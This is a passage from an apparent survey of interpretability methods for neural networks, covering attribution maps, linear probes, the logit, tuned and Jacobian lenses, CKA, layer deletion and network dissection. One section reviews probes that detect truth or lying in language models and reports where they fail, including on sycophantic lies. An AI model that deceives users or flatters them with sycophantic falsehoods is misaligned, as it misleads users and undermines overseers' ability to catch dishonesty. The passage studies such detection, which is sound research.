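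The worst case may not be typical, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and compared the effect with the attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method performed close to chance on images. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, and an attribution map may be more informative about a region than about a single pixel.

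Users of integrated gradients can reply that the method was built to divide up the difference from a baseline, and that 1 is the correct answer for both p and q. The mistake is to treat the score as a prediction of what a change would do, but people do make it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

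They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model many times with altered inputs. If a ten-pixel watermark affects the output, about 20,000 runs would detect the effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

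*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved a different limit, and the program Lean checked the proof. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair in order. Suppose two columns in a table are nearly identical. One trained model may rely on the first column and another on the second, with equal accuracy. A stable ranking must then either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two columns tied. This matters most to people who want to learn about the data, since someone investigating one finished model can accept that another model would have a different ranking.

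### From where to what and how

At best, an attribution map shows where in the input the evidence was, but not what the network detected there. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that seemed to be lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative inside. The researchers inferred that the network focuses on the lesions' boundaries. But a network that responds to a change in colour, a sharp outline or a particular size could produce the same map.

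A map also does not show how the network combined the evidence. It gives each input a single score, so it cannot show that one input matters only when another is present, as in the exclusive-or network. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they had not addressed the interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses. A map also does not force a network to rely on the regions it marks, whereas some systems of competing networks restrict the decision to selected evidence.

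DeGrave and colleagues learned more about what their networks had detected by using generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues invented. They trained generators to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, as the disease does, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the edges of the images. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label, so the changes included most of what the classifiers used. Because the generators made many changes at once, the test does not show how much each one mattered.

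## What information does each layer hold?

A linear probe tests a layer for a chosen property. A researcher freezes a trained network, runs inputs labelled for that property through it, saves the layer's activations, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. Repeating this for every layer and plotting accuracy against depth shows where the property becomes easy to read.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the method to image classifiers. Each probe computes

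prediction = softmax(W × h + b)

where h is the list of activations in a layer, W and b are the probe's own weights and biases, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged, and Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points.

In ResNet-50, probes trained to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes had an error of 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The error fell at almost every step, although the network was trained only to improve its final output. Part of the fall may come from the set-up, because the probes received one number per channel and deeper blocks have more channels. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks that each had 1,024 channels.

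Later layers do better even though a layer cannot add information about the input that earlier layers lacked. This is possible because probe accuracy measures how easily a simple classifier can read a property, not how much information the layer holds. The exclusive-or network from the opening section is an example. A linear probe on the two inputs gets at most three of the four cases right, while a probe on the hidden units can compute h1 − 2 × h2 and get all four. Yet the hidden layer holds less information than the inputs, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden activations.

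High probe accuracy also doesn't show that training put the property in the layer. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, random weights alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Probes can reveal parts of a network that do nothing useful. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past its first half. It trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through that half.

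### Grammar and meaning in BERT

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) applied the method to BERT, a transformer trained largely to fill in missing words. The paper used eight labelling tasks, including parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words (dependencies), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The probe received only the activations for the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT.

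Because a property may be spread over several layers, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ(ℓ) is the gain in score from adding layer ℓ, then

expected layer = sum of ℓ × Δ(ℓ) ÷ sum of Δ(ℓ)

Suppose a probe scores 70 on the input word vectors, then 80, 88 and 90 as three layers are added one at a time. The gains are 10, 8 and 2. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains, or (1 × 10 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2) ÷ 20 = 1.6. As a second measure, the researchers had one probe combine all the layers and recorded the weight on each layer.

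On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Older language-processing programs ran these steps in much the same order. Both the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT showed this order, but only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They switched to "organisation", meaning the team, only after the semantic-role probe had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked.

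Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly all of them. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but no single layer held everything a task needed. A systematic review, *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), describes the stages as gradual and overlapping. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites evidence that abstract features appear earlier in newer models such as Llama and OLMo, and that the middle layers often hold richer information than the last.

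The review also found that 85% of 147 probing studies recovered grammatical information. This is not conclusive, because a probe can score well without using much information from the network.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech. Tenney and colleagues predicted 89% of part-of-speech tags correctly from BERT's input word vectors, before any layer had combined the words. A probe can therefore get most tags right by memorising the usual tag for each word.

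*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. It gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random tags.

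They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting that probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6.

| Activations from | Linear probe, accuracy | Selectivity | Hidden-layer probe, accuracy | Selectivity |
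|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes identify parts of speech most accurately from ELMo's first layer, and they do hardly better on the second layer than on an untrained network. But the second layer scores higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to individual words being easier to recognise from the first layer, which lets probes there rely more on memorised answers.

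*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticised selectivity as a way to judge probes. It tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that success on a random task comes from the probe alone. The activations also help, because they identify the word.

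Researchers now design controls to test for specific shortcuts a probe could use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when the model answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was higher than the controls' by 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

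Controls can provide very strong evidence that information is present. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a string contains an odd number of 1s were right at least 99.97% of the time, while the controls stayed within 0.2 percentage points of chance. Even so, the network might never use that information.

### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT used information about a property by deleting that information and observing how BERT behaved. They trained a linear probe for the property, then removed the part of every activation that lay along the probe's direction. For a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of (2, 1), that part has length 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero on the probe. A new probe may still find the property along another direction,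 so they repeated the process until new probes did barely better than always giving the most common answer.

They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the altered activations of its last layer. BERT could see the words in this test, so its accuracy was 94% before the researchers altered the activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
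|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information from BERT's last layer did not harm its word predictions. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal, though they tested only six properties. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since removing the ends of phrases did the most damage at layer 6 when the word to be predicted was hidden.

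Removal and probing also pointed to different layers. Probes could read coarse parts of speech from every layer of the 12-layer BERT with over 80% accuracy, and Tenney and colleagues had placed them in the early layers. But removing this information hurt word prediction most at layer 11, where accuracy fell by 41 points. When the word was hidden, removal had the largest effect at layer 3, although probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the end of the network. How easily a property can be read from a layer therefore does not reliably show how much the network relies on it there.

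In the table, BERT's word-prediction accuracy falls to 7% when dependency labels are erased. To erase them, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, which would damage performance on almost any task. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random removal did more harm than targeted removal, both for dependency labels and for fine parts of speech. They then used two more precise methods, which removed only 41 directions for dependency labels, one per label. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with one method and 86.8% with the other, while removing 41 random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT does seem to use dependency information, but much less than the original result suggested.

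Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the phrase-boundary test. Excessive removal is less likely to have distorted that result, because it creates false damage and the test found no damage.

A model may still use information whose removal does no damage, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the information from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. *Refit the Probe* makes a related point in its subtitle, that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity.

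### Reading a layer in the model's own vocabulary

Probes need labelled examples and a researcher who knows what to look for. The logit lens needs neither. A blogger called nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using the language model GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and keeps a list of 1,600 numbers at each position. After the last layer, it multiplies the list by a fixed table, W, to get a score for each of 50,257 tokens. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the list h from a middle layer:

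logit lens(h) = softmax(norm(h) × W)

where "norm" rescales the list as the model itself does before the last step.

One test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which contains the words "We train GPT-3, an autoregressive language model". GPT-2 splits "autoregressive" into pieces, and after "an aut" the correct next piece is "oregressive". At a middle layer, the lens showed "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", a real word that makes no sense in the sentence. At later layers, the guess became "oregressive". After "175", the guess at a middle layer was "million" and the model's final prediction was a comma, but the text continued with "billion". In general, the guesses at the earliest layers were nonsense or shallow, and they moved gradually towards the final answer in later layers.

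The lens can miss information that a layer holds. Given a text that used "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked first only in the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of it until then. The lens can also show a word that may play no part in the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10.

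On some models the logit lens hardly works. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For two other models, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token.

One cause is that the lens ignores whatever the remaining layers always add. Suppose the first number in a list counts towards "cat" and the second towards "dog", and that later layers add (3, 0) on average, whatever the text. A middle layer with (1, 2) gives "dog" under the logit lens, but the model is heading for (4, 2), which gives "cat". Different layers may also represent the same feature along different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both:

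tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A × h + b)

Belrose and colleagues trained a separate A and b for each layer to match the model's final output as closely as possible. Because the target was the model's own output rather than the correct answers, training didn't reward the lens for learning things the model hadn't learned, which was Hewitt and Liang's worry about probes. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens on all the models tested. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions that most influenced the lens and found that these tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output too.

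But a lens trained to match the final answer may show that answer too soon. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic reported that the tuned lens has this problem, tending to "skip ahead" and miss intermediate steps. Anthropic's alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses gradients to measure how small changes in each layer's activations affect the final layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The lens therefore shows words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

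In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 silently. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. The last few layers showed the next piece of "crookedly".

The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they replaced the "Soccer" part of the activations with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five answers 88% of the time. This is good evidence that the model uses these parts of its activations when it reports what it is thinking of. But the part that the lens can describe with a few words accounts for at most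 10% of the variation in the activations, so the lens leaves most of what a layer holds undescribed.

A LessWrong post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The logit lens was first shown to work on GPT-2, so the Jacobian lens had less to correct there, and the result may not hold for much larger models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, also on LessWrong, called the Jacobian lens a straightforward upgrade, but said it finds a model's variables and not how the model computes them.

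### Probes on unfamiliar data

Many recent probes are designed to detect truth or honesty, in the hope of catching a model that outputs something it represents as false. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to tell from activations whether a statement is true, but that Levinstein and Herrmann showed such probes fail after simple changes to the statement, such as adding "not". A probe may detect something that merely correlates with truth in its training examples.

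Probes carry over to negated statements better in larger models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), they did so on none of six topics for Llama-2-7B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Applying probes to another kind of task is harder. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and did not transfer.

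*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that how well a probe for one kind of truth works on another depends on which kinds are compared. On Llama-3.3-70B, every probe scored above 0.95 (AUROC) on the kind of data it was trained on, and probes for five types of truth worked well on one another's data. Those probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another unusual form of lying scored about 0.28 on the five types, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it tended to rank true and false statements the wrong way round. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the other types in models before chat training, which suggests that this training moves the direction for sycophancy away from the others.

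The same weakness appears outside research on truth. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for how well language learners write lost 37.9% of their performance on unfamiliar collections of texts, apparently because they had picked up on language and topic instead. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's model struggle with long inputs and conversations with many turns. Probes for grammar seem to generalise better. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon usually worked on others, though accuracy was higher on the phenomenon they were trained on, by an average of 14% at the critical part of the sentence and 7% at the end.

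*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a truth probe can fail to transfer even when another linear readout could still recover the truth from the same activations, so the failure does not prove that the information is gone. If the model always answers honestly in the training examples, "this is true" and "this is what the model will say" give identical labels, and testing on similar examples cannot show which one the probe learned. The paper therefore recommends testing on cases where the possible targets give different labels.

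A probe that correctly identifies true statements may still not show what drives the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into features, then compared these with the direction of a truth probe. The features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily those that changed the model's behaviour when the researchers intervened on them. The researchers found considerably more of the influential features when they also considered how features activate, but they still had to intervene to separate the influential features from those that only the probe relied on.

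## How do layers differ, and which ones does a network need?

Unlike probes, some methods compare whole layers without a property chosen in advance. This is difficult because units have no fixed order. If two networks of the same design start from different random weights, the tenth unit in one need not match the tenth unit in the other, and one network may use five units to represent what the other represents with one. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already encountered this problem with NETtalk.

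### Comparing layers without matching units

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes each unit by the list of its activations over a set of images. A weighted sum of these lists is a "direction" in the layer. To compare two layers, the method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, first keeps the strongest directions in each, usually enough to account for 99% of the variation. It then finds the pair of directions, one from each layer, that correlate most closely, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The SVCCA score is the average of these correlations.

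In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 units of a layer. Even 100 well-chosen units could not match the accuracy of the best 20 directions, so the directions did not simply correspond to single units. Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer during training with its final state. Layers generally settled in order from the input upwards, except for some at the very top. The researchers then froze the layers one by one during training, starting from the input, which saved computation and improved accuracy on new images.

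Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared the relations between inputs instead. For every pair of inputs, their method multiplies the two activations of each unit and adds up the products. The result is a table, K, that shows which inputs the layer treats as similar. A second layer gives a second table, L, for the same inputs. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the tables agree:

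CKA = sum of K(i,j) × L(i,j) ÷ √(sum of K(i,j)² × sum of L(i,j)²)

The sums cover all pairs of inputs i and j, including each input paired with itself. Before making the tables, the program shifts each unit's activations so that they average zero. Here are three small layers that already meet this condition:

| Input | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 0, 2 | 1 |
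| 3 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 | −1 |
| 4 | −1, −1 | −2, 0 | −1 |

The entry for inputs 1 and 4 is (1 × −1) + (1 × −1) = −2 in layer A's table and (2 × −2) + (0 × 0) = −4 in layer B's. Every entry in B's table is twice the corresponding entry in A's, so their CKA is 1, although no unit in B matches a unit in A. Layer C keeps only A's first unit. Multiplying each entry in A's table by the corresponding entry in C's and adding the products gives 16. The squared entries add up to 32 for A and 16 for C, so CKA is 16 ÷ √(32 × 16), or about 0.71. SVCCA would give A and C a score of 1, because C's only direction has a perfect match in A.

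Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten networks of the same design, trained from different random weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, and SVCCA did so 10% or 15% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the correlations. Methods that allow any weighted sum are unreliable for wide layers because, if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, some weighted sum of its units can reproduce any pattern over those inputs. A match is then no evidence that two layers are similar. On transformers, whose layers all had the same width, every measure passed the test.

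CKA also revealed layers that contributed little. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which supported this finding. The probes were a necessary check because, as *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out, high CKA means only that layers arrange the inputs in a similar way, not that a layer merely copies its input.

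Separately trained networks were more similar to each other when their layers were wider, and the early layers converged first. Networks trained on different collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, also had similar early layers, but their later layers differed.

### Changing the score without changing the answers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can depend heavily on a few inputs. They copied a layer's activations for thousands of images and, in the copy, moved the activations of a single image far from the rest. This drastically lowered the CKA between the two versions. In another test, they moved a whole class further from the others, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to zero, even though the same linear classifier sorted both versions with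 over 90% accuracy.

They also retrained a network to keep its original outputs while changing its CKA map, the grid of CKA values between every pair of layers. The resulting maps looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%.

This matters for conclusions that rest on the maps alone. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used CKA to compare networks of different sizes and found a large block of similar layers towards the end of very wide or deep networks. Later work traced the block to a few dominant inputs. Davari and colleagues removed the block from networks up to five times the normal width, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

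A network can keep the same outputs while working differently inside, so a change in its CKA map does not necessarily mean that CKA is wrong. The experiments with moved activations are stronger evidence, because the researchers knew exactly what had changed. Davari and colleagues did not want to discredit CKA, and noted that some of these changes may not occur in many applications. They recommended using several measures and considering what kind of similarity each one captures.

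One alternative, model stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA can differ considerably from the similarity that stitching measures. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes comparisons in which CKA tracked differences in behaviour better than correlation methods did, but no measure was consistently best.

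### Does training compress the input?

Researchers have also compared layers by how much information they retain. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) plotted each layer as a point on an "information plane", with its information about the input on the horizontal axis and its information about the correct label on the vertical axis.

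Their networks had 12 yes-or-no inputs, which allow 4,096 patterns, and up to seven hidden layers of 2 to 12 units each. The units used tanh, a function that converts any number to one between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, a phase they called fitting. In a much longer second phase, compression, the layers lost information about the input. The researchers attributed compression to randomness in training, where each update is calculated from a random sample of examples. Once the errors are small, the updates mostly move the weights at random, and in their account this erases details the network does not need. They believed compression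 was largely responsible for deep networks' success on new examples. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, however, compression also removed information about the label.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also argued that interpreting single units could be meaningless, because networks with very different weights followed similar paths on the plane. But a unit in one network can have a clear role even if many different networks can do the same task equally well.

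In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed the theory's account of training. Without rounding or noise, a continuous activation can identify its input exactly, and its mutual information with a continuous input is generally infinite. Researchers get a finite value by sorting activations into bins, but the network does not use those bins. Using a single hidden unit, Saxe and colleagues showed how binning and the tanh function can together produce compression.

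Suppose the input is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the unit multiplies it by a weight that grows during training. The tanh output is divided into 30 bins between −1 and 1, and the ReLU output into 100 bins between 0 and the largest activation, 10.

| Weight | Tanh activations | Information (bits) | ReLU activations | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0 |
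| 0.5 | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 2 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −1.00, −1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1 | 0, 0, 5, 10 | 1.5 |

With tanh, the four inputs occupy two bins, then four, then two again, so the measured information rises and then falls although nothing random has happened. With ReLU, large activations stay apart, so the measured information does not fall.

When Saxe and colleagues repeated the original experiment with ReLU, the hidden layers of full networks also showed no compression. They then removed the randomness from training by calculating every update from all the training examples, and the tanh networks still compressed. Compression did not reliably go with success on new examples. Some tanh networks compressed while overfitting, and some networks did well without compressing. In one experiment, 70 of 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task. The network lost information about those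 inputs while it was learning from the other 30, not in a later phase.

According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) in *Information Bottleneck*, the original authors replied during the public review of the critique that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimation methods and still found no such phases, but in 2019 another team used a new method and found both in that ReLU example.

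Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take at most 256 values, so that they could calculate the information exactly instead of estimating it. Every layer showed fitting, and the output layer always showed compression. Of the hidden layers, only the last compressed in networks with tanh, and none did in networks with ReLU. Compression was therefore not just a product of the bins, but it is not a general feature of training. Layers with many units lost no information, which makes compression an unlikely explanation for the success of large networks. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reprinted a version of the original paper that still claimed two distinct phases.

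### Deleting, swapping and resetting layers

These comparisons don't show whether a network needs a particular layer. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) tested this by deleting layers from trained image classifiers. Deleting any one layer from VGG, an ordinary 15-layer network, reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, arranged in 54 blocks, deleting one block usually made no noticeable difference. Deleting a block that reduces the image's resolution did lower accuracy, but only modestly.

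A residual block adds its result to its input:

output = x + f(x)

If someone deletes a block from a residual network, the block's input passes on unchanged, so the next block receives something close to what it received in training. In VGG, each layer replaces its input, so deleting one gives the next layer numbers unlike those it received in training.

Veit and colleagues described a residual network as a collection of paths, since a signal can go through each block or around it. Three blocks give eight paths, and deleting one block leaves four. In a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, deleting ten blocks leaves about one path in a thousand, yet the error was only around 20%, compared with 90% for guessing. Swapping blocks also raised the error gradually. During training, most of the gradient came through paths between 10 and 34 layers deep, so the network's effective depth was much smaller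 than 110 layers. The paths are not separate networks that vote on the answer, because they share blocks.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset the weights of trained networks one layer at a time, either to their random values from before training or to new random values. In a small, fully connected network for handwritten digits, restoring the first layer's old weights destroyed accuracy, while restoring those of any other layer did almost no harm. Giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The later layers had barely needed training, but the trained first layer worked only with the particular random weights they started with.

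Zhang and colleagues called a layer "critical" if resetting it ruined the network and "ambient" if it made little difference. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not predict which type it was. In VGG, the critical layers were near the input, while in residual networks they were spread across the stages. Wider networks had fewer critical layers. Harder tasks produced more of them; for example, several blocks that a small residual network could do without on CIFAR-10 became sensitive to resetting when it had to classify ImageNet photographs.

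Resetting one layer at a time can make a network look more redundant than it is. A residual network with 152 layers misclassified 31.7% of ImageNet photographs. Resetting a single block, other than the first in each stage, raised the error to 32.4% on average. But when Zhang and colleagues removed every block except the first in each stage and trained what was left, the error was 41.5%.

### Which layers do language models need?

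Transformers also add each layer's result to the existing list of numbers, so they should tolerate deletions. Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer barely worsened the model's text predictions.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers from large language models and swapped neighbouring layers. Without further training, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting text, and models with more layers were more robust.

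Layers look less redundant on longer tasks. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that after layers were deleted or inserted, language models scored zero on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and on HumanEval, a programming test. The researchers had to use multiple-choice questions to compare the layers, and found that those in the first half mattered most. One likely reason is that small errors accumulate over a long answer. If a deletion gives each token an independent 5% chance of changing, a 100-token solution has a 0.6% chance of coming out unchanged. A layer that seems redundant when the model predicts the next word may therefore be necessary for a long calculation.

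Newer experiments trace how deleting a layer affects the rest of the network. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes a method by Csordás and colleagues that skips one layer's addition and measures how much each later layer's activations change. One variant measures only the effect on predictions for later tokens. The method can show whether a layer produces something that later computation uses or only changes the current prediction. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied layer skipping to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It found that the models underuse their depth regardless of size, training or task difficulty.

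A model can also learn to skip layers. *What Layers When* (2025) added trained gates that control how much of the network each token uses. On long reasoning tasks, this saved 15% to 20% of the computation while keeping more than 90% of the accuracy. The gates gave more computation to punctuation, to the marker at the start of a text and to words that carry much of the content. The layers a model needs therefore vary from token to token, which can't be seen in an average over a whole text.

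Deleting a layer, like other forms of ablation, does not show what the layer did. Lad and colleagues ran further experiments and proposed that models process text in four stages. They suggest that early layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units, and the next layers build features that represent the task and the things the text mentions. From about halfway, the model turns these features into candidate next words, and the last layer removes features that would interfere with the prediction. This order is consistent with logit lens results in GPT-2. But the stages are a hypothesis about groups of layers, and they do not specify which features a layer computes or how it combines them.

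## Do single neurons stand for recognisable things?

Some units in image networks seem to detect lamps, and others trees or faces. Researchers used to find such units by looking through pictures for one unit at a time. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the search in *Network Dissection*. They assembled over 60,000 images in which people had labelled about 1,200 concepts, mostly by outlining them. The concepts included colours, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects. For each unit in a classifier, a program looked for the concept whose labelled areas best matched the areas that activated the unit.

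A unit here is a channel, with one activation for every position in the image. The program sets a threshold that only the strongest 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. It enlarges each grid of activations to the size of the image and marks every pixel above the threshold. It then calculates, for each concept,

overlap = (pixels both marked and labelled) ÷ (pixels marked, labelled or both)

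Suppose a channel marks 800 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 1,000, and the two areas share 300. The overlap is 300 ÷ (800 + 1,000 − 300) = 0.2. The label "ceiling" covers 6,000 pixels and shares more of them with the channel, 400, but its overlap is only 400 ÷ 6,400, or about 0.06. The program therefore labels the channel "lamp".

Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector if its best overlap was above 0.04. This threshold is low, because two areas of equal size reach it by sharing less than 8% of their pixels. But it is well above chance, because two areas that each cover a random 0.5% of the pixels have an expected overlap of about 0.0025.

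The researchers also compared the program's labels with people's judgements, using a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes:

| Layer | Channels | Channels people could describe | Share of those where the program's label fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 71% |

Colour and texture detectors were the most common in the early layers, while detectors for objects and their parts appeared mostly in the last layers. A later study of VGG-16 found that the 512 channels in the network's last convolutional layer included detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

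The program can give only labels from its list. It also reports just the best match, so a channel that responds to lamps and to something quite different is still labelled a lamp detector.

### Single units or any direction?

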